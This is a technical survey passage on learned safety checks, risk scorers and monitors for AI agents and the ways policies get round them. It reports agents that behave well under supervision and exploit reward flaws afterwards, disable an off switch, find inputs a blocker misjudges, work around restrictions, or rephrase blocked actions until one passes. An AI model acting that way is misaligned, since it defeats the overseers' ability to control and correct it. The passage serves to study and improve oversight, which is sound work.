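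The margin also required adjustments that were, on average, 56 times as large as the ordinary barrier's. When an adversary disturbed the controller by up to 0.1, toxicity crossed the limit in 18% of trials with the margin and 55% with the ordinary barrier. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, which generate discrete tokens and have many more layers, heads and possible states.

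### From the learned barrier to real harm

Suppose a language model would give harmful responses to 200 of 1,000 prompts, and the classifier that labels the training data recognises 180 of those responses as harmful. A barrier that matched the classifier exactly and never failed would prevent those 180 and leave the other 20. Steering might also turn some of the 180 into harmful text that the classifier misses. Tran and colleagues used the same model for training labels and safety scores, as in the InferenceGuard tests, so the 0.0% for Gemma excludes any harmful responses that model missed.

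Even a perfect text classifier would not be enough for agents that act through software. In the earlier database example, another team could delete one of the last two copies without any record of it in the transcript. The model's hidden vector would be the same as if both copies still existed, so any barrier computed from it would give the same value whether the agent's next deletion is harmless or destroys the data. A larger margin or more training data can't separate the two cases.

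Labels based on consequences would help with harms that are visible in the transcript. An operator could label hidden vectors with the costs that the outside counter recorded after each command, instead of a classifier's rating of the text. The barrier would then learn which situations tend to precede real damage. But when a command runs, its output enters the transcript from outside the model, and the next hidden vector can change abruptly. BarrierSteer's theorem doesn't cover these jumps, so the operator would still have to measure how often the complete system causes harm.

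## Learned risk scorers for language-model agents

A barrier on hidden vectors requires access to the language model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Such a company can still add a risk scorer, a second learned model that rates the danger of the agent's proposed action or of its trajectory so far (the sequence of actions and results). Most scorers need only the transcript, so they work at the lowest access level.

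### Between a proposed action and its execution

The program around a language-model agent normally executes each tool call (a structured request to run a command, send an email or use some other tool) at once. With a scorer, it does the following:

1. Hold back the proposed call.
2. Send the scorer the user's request, the list of available tools, the earlier calls with their results, and the proposed call.
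3. Receive a rating, which may be a number, a category or a yes-or-no verdict.
4. Execute the call if the rating is low enough. Otherwise block it, then tell the agent why, ask a person or end the task.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a scorer with these inputs and distinguishes between a risk being present and the agent acting unsafely. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger. An agent that reads the page, ignores the instruction and continues its task has done nothing unsafe, so a scorer that flags the page alone raises a false alarm.

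The procedure resembles a check that uses a cost critic, but the numbers mean different things.

| Property | Cost critic | Typical risk scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Expected cost, such as incidents or deleted files | A score between 0 and 1, or a verdict |
| Horizon | All remaining steps of the episode | The proposed action, sometimes a few steps more |
| Consistency | Each prediction equals the immediate cost plus the expected next prediction | No rule connects one step's score to the next |
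| Budget | The threshold is what remains of the budget | The threshold is the same at every step |
| Training distribution | Ideally, episodes from the policy and check together | Labelled transcripts, often from other agents or collections of attacks |

A scorer trained on safe and unsafe labels may give the same score to harms of very different sizes. Suppose one call has an 80% chance of deleting a scratch file, and another has an 80% chance of deleting a database that the operator values as much as 1,000 scratch files. The scorer may rate both calls at 0.8, whereas a cost critic that measures harm in scratch files would predict 0.8 and 800.

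A fixed threshold also lets small risks add up over many actions, as in the insulin controller. InferenceGuard's critic instead predicts whether a whole response will end within budget.

*Parallax* (2026) reports false alarms from a classifier applied to inputs unlike its training data. The strictest configuration tested blocked 18 of 50 ordinary development actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads), which reported a confidence of 1.00 each time. It had been trained on the text of attacks but was rating file writes and emails. The default configuration sent such actions to a different evaluator and blocked none of the 50.

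### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

An agent may not need a second model to score risk if its own model already recognises dangerous actions and avoids them. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far agents act on what their models know about risk. They ran agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools' responses, and collected 934 trajectories. An automatic evaluator found a risky action in 524 of them. After removing duplicates and checking by hand, the researchers kept 328 and turned each into three tests, which they gave to nine models.

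| Test | What the model receives | What counts as a pass | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short, abstract description of the situation and the action | Calling it risky | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | The full trajectory, including the risky action | Calling it risky | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | The trajectory up to just before the risky action | Continuing with no risk at all, according to a language-model evaluator | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

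Some of the first gap probably comes from the wording. One abstract description mentions that the agent deleted files without verifying their importance, which nearly reveals the answer. Every case is also risky, so the study provides no false-alarm rate, and a model that called everything risky would score perfectly on the first two tests.

The 13.3% overstates how often agents go wrong in general, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already done something risky. Of all 934 trajectories, 56% contained a risky action. Still, the second gap is large, and it didn't shrink as general ability increased across the nine models (rank correlation −0.06). Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, and all date from early 2025 or before.

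A model that recognises risks far more often than it avoids them can be used to check its own actions. Tang and colleagues gave each agent a verifier, a separate call to the same model that judges the proposed action. If the verifier finds a risk, it returns a critique and the agent proposes another action. Before the verifier runs, an abstractor rewrites the trajectory as a general description, because the models recognised risks best in that form. In one example, the verifier without the abstractor flagged the date range of some financial records. With the abstractor, it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

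Averaged over eight models, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. Tang and colleagues report this as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The share of risky continuations fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a relative fall of 64%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt, without any verifier, raised the pass rate to 45.3%. In tests with one of the models, a single round of critique gave most of the benefit.

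Helpfulness averaged 1.18 out of 3 with the verifier and 1.17 with safety instructions, so the extra safety reduced helpfulness little, if at all, on these tasks. But all the tasks contained a risk, and nobody measured whether the verifier also slows the agent down with objections on harmless ones.

### DreamGuard

Tang and colleagues' verifier calls a large model before every action and can miss a risk that builds up slowly. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small, fast scorer for such cases. The scorer carries forward a summary of the earlier steps and predicts how the next action will change that summary.

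DreamGuard processes each proposed action in three stages:

1. A frozen language model with 4 billion parameters converts the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into vectors of 2,560 numbers.
2. A recurrent network combines these vectors with its summary of the trajectory and predicts the state that would follow the action. This network is the latent world model. It predicts hidden vectors, so it never has to generate the text of a future observation.
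3. One output rates the immediate hazard of the action, and another rates the prefix risk, the danger that has accumulated over the trajectory.

The summary has a fixed size, so the recurrent network's work per step doesn't grow with the transcript. Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict the vector of the next observation, then trained it on trajectories with a marked first hazardous step, $t_{\text{haz}}$. The label for immediate hazard is 1 at a hazardous step and 0 elsewhere. The label for prefix risk is also 1 at the hazard, and it starts to rise three steps earlier:

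$$y_t^{\text{pre}} = e^{-(t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/1.5} \qquad \text{for } 1 \le t_{\text{haz}} - t \le 3.$$

If the first hazard is at step 8, the labels for steps 5, 6 and 7 are 0.26, 0.51 and 1, and all earlier labels are 0. If the hazard has a cost of 1, an undiscounted cost critic trained on the same trajectory would have a label of 1 at every step from the first step on. Prefix risk is therefore a short-range warning, though the network can use the whole history to predict it.

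#### Pass, hold or block

DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk scores in two ways, with an average that gives recent steps more weight and a plain average over the last few steps. It then combines these averages with the immediate-hazard score by a rule called noisy-or, which in its standard form is

$$S_t = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the three inputs and the $w_i$ are weights. With weights of 1 and inputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the fused score is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so several weak signals can trigger an intervention together. The formula gives a probability only if the inputs are independent. Two of DreamGuard's inputs average the same scores, so it partly counts the same evidence twice.

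The program blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold. If the fused score alone reaches a separate threshold, the program holds the action and responds cautiously. Otherwise, the program allows the action.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration, using the highest score in each safe trajectory. When there are too few trajectories for the permitted false-alarm rate, they use the largest of these scores, although the guarantee requires an infinite threshold. With 20 trajectories and a target of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate could be about 1 in 21, or 4.8%. As in value-filtered decoding, the calibration limits unnecessary interventions but not missed hazards.

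#### Detection, false alarms and delay

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards such as prompt injection.

| Benchmark | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
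| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 safe and 27 unsafe trajectories. If so, the 3.7% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. With the same thresholds, SafetyDrift flagged almost three in ten safe trajectories on AgentDojo, so an operator would need to recalibrate them for a new kind of task.

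On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, by 3.63 steps on average. Since the prefix-risk label reaches back only three steps, some of these alarms came at steps where the training label was 0. The scorer may have detected signs of danger earlier than its labels marked them, or it may have reacted to the type of task, but the metric counts the alarm as a success in either case.

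In one published example, an agent has to update a vulnerable software package. Over the first seven steps, the fused score rises to 0.341 and then falls to 0.007. At the eighth step it jumps to 0.921, and DreamGuard holds the action. A calibrated prediction of expected cost could jump from 0.007 to 0.921 less than 1% of the time, because the average of the next predictions has to equal the current one when no cost has occurred. The example also shows how much depends on labels, since the marked hazard is a request to the public website that distributes Python packages, which many engineers would consider routine in such a task.

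Removing parts of DreamGuard mostly increased its false alarms on ASSE-Security. Without the recurrent network, it flagged every unsafe trajectory but also 73.7% of safe ones. Without the prefix-risk output, it caught 83.4% of unsafe trajectories, slightly more than the full system, and flagged 24.9% of safe ones. Accumulated risk was therefore most useful there for avoiding false alarms.

#### Against other scorers

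Lin and colleagues also attached several scorers to a live agent based on GPT-5.1 and gave it 100 cases with simulated tools. AgentDoG-1.5 is a trained guard model, SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's consequences, and TRACES tracks the state of the trajectory. TS-Guard comes from *ToolSafe* (2026), which proposes using a trained model to judge each tool call separately because earlier guards reasoned too slowly to do so.

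| Scorer | Safe outcome in unsafe cases (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard leads TS-Guard by three cases. The calibration for this test allowed alarms on up to 60% of safe trajectories, yet the agent completed only two fewer harmless tasks than it did with no scorer. The tasks had at most six steps, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

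On recorded trajectories, some of the other scorers did worse than chance. TRACES, for example, flagged 16.2% of unsafe trajectories and 21.8% of safe ones on Agent Security Bench, although it flagged 96.3% of unsafe trajectories and 33.3% of safe ones on SafetyDrift. DreamGuard's developers ran all these comparisons, and the other scorers' developers might have adapted their own systems better. The difference in speed is harder to dispute because it is so large. Over 200 calls, DreamGuard's average delay adds up to 5 seconds and SafePred's to about 35 minutes.

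### Scorers in deployed coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both run scorers on their coding agents, and both report figures from real use as well as constructed tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scorer that replaces most requests for the user's permission. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the scorer. For other calls, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged.

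The scorer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might bias the scorer toward approval, and the tools' outputs, which might contain injected instructions. Removing them also improved detection in Anthropic's tests. Without the outputs, however, the scorer can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query result from one it made up.

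Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With reasoning about flagged calls | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the scorer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside tests that found a miss rate of up to 81% and in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the scorer's scope. The exemption for edits inside the project folder may account for some of those actions.

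In August 2026, Anthropic made the scorer the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the scorer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding trajectories. The scorer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment.

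OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which its coding agent, Codex, can act freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asks the user after the other 3. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues state that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

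#### Monitoring whole sequences

These reviewers judge one call at a time, even when they see earlier ones, and so do most production guardrails, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was no longer enough for an internal model built to work for very long periods. In some sessions, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and the model sometimes worked around its restrictions. OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

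OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates. The replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, which makes the result harder to interpret.

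OpenAI has monitored its ordinary coding agents on a much larger scale, but only after they act. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company had reviewed tens of millions of internal trajectories over five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this doesn't measure how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

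### False alarms over a long task

A low false-alarm rate per step can still interrupt most long tasks. If false alarms are independent and each harmless step has a probability $f$ of causing one, the share of harmless $n$-step tasks with at least one interruption is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If false alarms are independent across steps, a scorer with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$ of safe 200-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.026%, or one false alarm in 3,900 steps.

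Most alarms are also false when danger is rare. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks of 200 steps each, and one step in a thousand is dangerous. Then 200 steps are dangerous and 199,800 are harmless. The first and third rows of the table use Anthropic's measured rates.

| False alarms per harmless step | Dangerous steps caught | Harmless tasks interrupted | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
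|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 93.4% | Nearly 100% | 16,983 | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 87% | 1,998 | 180 | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | 83% | 55% | 799 | 166 | 17% |
| 0.026% | 83% | 5% | 52 | 166 | 76% |

When dangerous steps are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If one step in 1,000 were dangerous and a scorer caught every one with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 9% of its alarms would be real. If one step in 100,000 were dangerous, Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% and detection rate of 83% would give about one real alarm in 480. A person who reviews that many false alarms will probably start approving steps by reflex, as Anthropic's testers did.

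False alarms aren't independent, because a scorer that misreads a user's request may object to every later step of the same task. In the extreme case, a scorer with a false alarm rate of 1% per step could flag every step of 1% of tasks and none in the others. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. That is far below the 55% expected over 200 calls if false alarms were independent, so its sessions are probably much shorter than 200 calls, or the blocks cluster.

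Calibrating on the highest score in a trajectory, as DreamGuard does, works without any assumption about this dependence. But the calibration holds only for trajectories of similar length. If the threshold gives false alarms in 5% of ten-step tasks and the alarms are independent, it gives them in $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ of 200-step tasks.

An operator can also give the scorer fewer decisions to make. In OpenAI's illustration, a sandbox handled 93% of 10,000 actions without a learned judgement, and the reviewer denied only 7. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, only 13% of harmless 200-action tasks would include a mistaken denial. The sandbox then has to be safe for everything the agent can do inside it.

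### Turning a risk score into a cost critic

A risk score can be counted against a budget only if it predicts an amount of cost. Suppose the operator assigns a cost of 1 to destroying data that has no backup, and allows an average cost of 0.1 per task. If a scorer gives the true probability that each action will destroy such data, the program can subtract that probability from the budget each time it executes an action. A task with 200 routine steps at 0.0003 each uses 0.06, which leaves enough for one action with a 4% risk.

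The calculation requires accuracy at very low probabilities. If every estimate is too low by 0.001, the error over 200 steps is 0.2, twice the budget. Even showing with 95% confidence that a group of actions causes harm less than once in 1,000 executions takes about 3,000 executions without an incident. None of the published results for these scorers include such a test. They report how well a score separates safe cases from unsafe ones, which it can do perfectly even if every probability is wrong.

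The sum also leaves out later harm. To include it, the operator would replace labels like DreamGuard's with the cost-to-go recorded in episodes collected while the scorer was running. The operator could then group new steps by predicted cost-to-go and compare each group's prediction with its actual average. The score would be in units of cost and cover the rest of the episode, so the program could compare it with the remaining budget.

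Anthropic's limit on blocked actions is the closest thing to a budget in these deployments. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program prompts a person to take over, or ends the task if nobody is available. But the limit counts only actions that caused no harm because they never ran, so a dangerous action that the scorer misses does not add to the count.

Until the limit applies, Anthropic's fallback is to return the reason for the block and let the agent try something else. This makes false alarms less disruptive but gives a dangerous plan more chances. If the agent answers each block with another version of the same action, and the scorer independently misses each version 17% of the time, the chance that one gets through before a third block is $1 - 0.83^3 = 43\%$. A capable agent may succeed more often than that. DreamGuard has no equivalent step because, as Lin and colleagues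 acknowledge, it doesn't generate a replacement action.

The scorer can also become unavailable. *AgentTrust* argues that a guardrail should then fail safe, which for most tool calls means executing nothing. Stopping a task halfway can also do harm, so an operator should test this fallback by blocking random steps in some harmless tasks, disconnecting the scorer in others, and measuring the harm caused by what the agent leaves behind.

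## How a capable policy can end up steering around the check

A scorer that catches 90% of dangerous actions in recorded transcripts may catch fewer once it controls what an agent does. The actions that reach execution are then no longer a random sample, and four processes can fill them with the check's mistakes:

- The check selects among many candidates and so favours the ones its critic underrates.
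- Training under the check rewards actions that avoid intervention.
- A frozen in-context learner adapts to the refusals in its history.
- Cost moves to outcomes that the critic doesn't score.

None of these requires the policy to have any aim of getting past the check.

### Selecting the critic's mistakes

Suppose a policy proposes 16 actions, each with a true cost of 10, and the remaining budget is 8. The check should reject them all, but the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.77, so the lowest score averages $10 - 2 \times 1.77 \approx 6.5$, well within the budget.

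| Candidates | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 4 | 7.9 | 50% |
| 16 | 6.5 | 94% |
| 64 | 5.3 | Over 99.9% |

A pessimistic estimate helps only if its margin grows with the number of candidates. To keep the chance of a wrong pass at 5%, the operator would have to add 1.3 to the score if there is one candidate, but 3.5 to each score if there are 16.

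Selecting the action with the lowest score also lowers the true cost when true costs differ between actions. If the true costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the same standard deviation as the errors, the lowest of 16 scores averages 5.0 and the selected action has an average true cost of 7.5. The score is too low by 2.5 on average, but the action is still better than a random one. As long as errors are equally large for every kind of action, adding candidates keeps lowering the average true cost of the selected action.

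A few badly misjudged candidates can reverse this. Suppose the critic is exact for ordinary actions, whose costs vary as before, but 2% of proposals are unusual actions that it scores at 0 although they cost 20. The action with the lowest score then has an average true cost of 10.2 with one candidate, 8.9 with four, 10.2 with 16 and 16.0 with 64. The average rises in the larger samples because they are more likely to contain an unusual action, which then gets the lowest score.

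### Over-optimising a learned score

Best-of-N sampling from a language model shows the same rise and fall when a learned reward model picks the response. A reward model that overrates a response makes the same kind of error as a cost critic that underestimates an action's cost. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each reasoning question from a 3-billion-parameter model. Each question had a correct answer, so they could check the reward model's choice against it.

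Yu and colleagues also tried penalizing unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, using only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so subtracting its prediction error from the reward penalizes them. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of attempts, then the accuracy at 512 attempts.

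| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on the questions it was trained for and removed about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On both other sets, choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model, so the reward model was probably doing more harm than good there. However, penalizing unfamiliar actions has a drawback for a safety check. If a driving policy hardly ever brakes, the penalty would count against braking in an emergency.

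In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. According to their theorem, if a method selects more strongly as one setting increases, such as the number of samples, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. An operator could therefore add samples until true reward starts to fall.

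Khalaf and colleagues state that average true reward has at most one turning point as selection for high scores gets stronger. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses with scores in the top 10% and 0 for the rest, except that it is also 0 between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%. Keeping the best-scoring response then gives an average true reward of 0.95 with 50 samples, 0.18 with 20,000 and almost 1 with 10 million, so there are two turning points. For this method, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Their algorithm for finding the best setting also needs a sample of responses whose true reward is known. For a cost critic, that means observing the actual cost of the chosen actions.

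### Learning under a check

A frozen policy can't learn from its check, but the next version can if the developer trains it while the check is running. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what different algorithms learn in this case. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds to an ordinary decision process a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. With no check, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. With a hard filter, it is 0 for blocked actions and the renormalised probability for the rest, as in value-filtered decoding.

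$P_A$ depends on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy somewhere else or reads its hidden activations before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways that learning can work against a check. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours states where the check interferes less, as when a courier moves to an unmonitored depot. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that pass the check in the current state, such as one that behaves well only in the supervisor's test.

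#### Which algorithms ignore the check

Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that earn the most. The check affects what a policy earns, so these methods have both incentives. Q-learning instead estimates the value of each executed action from the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers every action, including those the check would block, and $P_A$ doesn't appear. Q-learning therefore has neither incentive and converges to the policy that would be best without the check, even though the check was active throughout training.

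Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of a single next action instead of the maximum. If it draws that action from the agent's own policy (Virtual Sarsa), it ignores the check, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that the system executed (Empirical Sarsa), its values include the effect of future interventions. But the agent still chooses its current action as though the system will execute it unchanged, so it has only the state incentive.

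The convergence proofs assume that the system stores a separate value for every state-action pair and executes every action in every state infinitely often. A check that always blocks an action violates the second assumption, and the estimate for that action never changes from its starting value. Empirical Sarsa also needs its equations to have a solution, and Langlois and Everitt construct a case where no solution exists.

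#### Simulation, off switches and whisky

In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the environment.

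| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| For comparison, never exploiting | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

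Empirical Sarsa shifted to exploiting the reward flaw where there was no supervision. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well during testing and exploits the flaw afterwards, even though it only compared policies by their total reward. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning here despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see from its repeated blocked attempts that the reward is flawed.

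Ignoring modifications to an agent's actions isn't always desirable. In a second environment, an agent could disable an off switch that might stop it. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them, regardless of whether the change was a safeguard or harm the agent did to itself.

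The developer can sometimes determine whether a policy learns to avoid intervention by choosing which action to record. If the proposed action is recorded instead of the executed one, the intervention looks like part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt's analysis doesn't establish whether policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, do the same. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, behaved differently from all the other algorithms in a further test, and they left its behaviour to future work.

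#### A blocker that an agent learned to get past

An earlier experiment shows how a policy's learning can affect a check that is itself a trained network. For *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues watched agents play Atari games for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. They then trained a network, the blocker, to make the same decisions and let it take over. In the game Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents tend to learn to do this because dying at the right moment lets them replay the level and score more points.

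The blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die, in a part of the screen that looked different from the blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. The agent had been exploring at random and repeating whatever scored well, which amounts to a search for inputs the blocker misjudges.

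In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving too low on the screen, the blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek the catastrophe. The difference was probably how well the training examples covered the ways to fail.

### Training with the filter that will be deployed

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 recommended training a policy under the filter that will later control it. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and the replacement keeps the system inside. Safe policies pass through such a filter unchanged, so the best of them keeps its full return, and no filtered policy can earn more because it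 executes only safe actions. Training to maximise filtered reward therefore finds the best safe policy, provided the training algorithm converges and episodes start inside the safe set.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied the idea to four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then held the filter fixed and trained the playing policy through it. They call this method S2C. They compared it with four other training methods, and also added the same filter to the finished policies of those methods. The arrows in the table show the effect of adding the filter.

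| Training method | Games won | Games without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% |
| S2C, trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Adding a filter afterwards made every policy safer but hardly improved their play. In a version with one attacker and one defender, it reduced the first method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter kept interrupting these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions, whereas the S2C policy had learned to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding needless overrides.

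#### When cooperation is safe

A policy can avoid being overridden by a perfect filter only by proposing a safe action. If the filter is learned, the policy can also propose an unsafe action that the filter misjudges, and training rewards both ways of avoiding an override. Both theorems assume perfect filters, and Wu and colleagues leave imperfect ones as an open question. Their theorem also requires opponents to take only safe actions.

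Their results show no sign that the S2C policy learned to use the filter's mistakes. It had a violation in 10.0% of games, compared with 8.5% to 15.7% for policies that had never trained with the filter. But a violation loses the game, so the policy had nothing to gain from those mistakes. In Road Runner, the agent scored more by dying, so it gained points from every mistake the blocker made.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the policy earns more reward by moving towards harm. A simulated object must stay within 1 unit of a central point but earns the most reward 2 units away. A critic predicts the worst harm to come, and a second network, the filter, learns the smallest correction that makes a proposed action acceptable to the critic. The policy trains through the filter on reward alone, while the critic and filter keep learning from stored experience.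 All evaluation episodes were safe when they started where safety was possible. When Zhang and colleagues froze the finished filter and trained a new policy through it, 99.98% of episodes were safe, so the new policy found few errors in the filter to exploit. However, the task has only two state variables, and they evaluated the safest of three late versions from each run.

A filter's activity log doesn't show whether the policy is cooperating with the filter or evading it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter made fewer corrections as training went on, probably because the car drove better. But suppose a filter stops 18 of the 20 unsafe actions a policy proposes in every 100 steps, and later stops only 2. If the policy now proposes an average of 2.2 unsafe actions and the filter still stops 90% of them,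 about 0.2 get through. If the policy still proposes 20, but most are of a kind the filter misses, 18 get through. Telling these cases apart requires a count of real costs, kept outside both the policy and the filter.

### Adapting to refusals without training

A policy that learns in context can still adapt to its history when its weights are frozen. When a check rejects a tool call and returns a reason, the rejection and the reason both enter the transcript. A language model has been trained on many texts in which someone hits an error and tries another way, so it is likely to do the same. Its next proposal may be safer, or it may only lack the feature that triggered the rejection.

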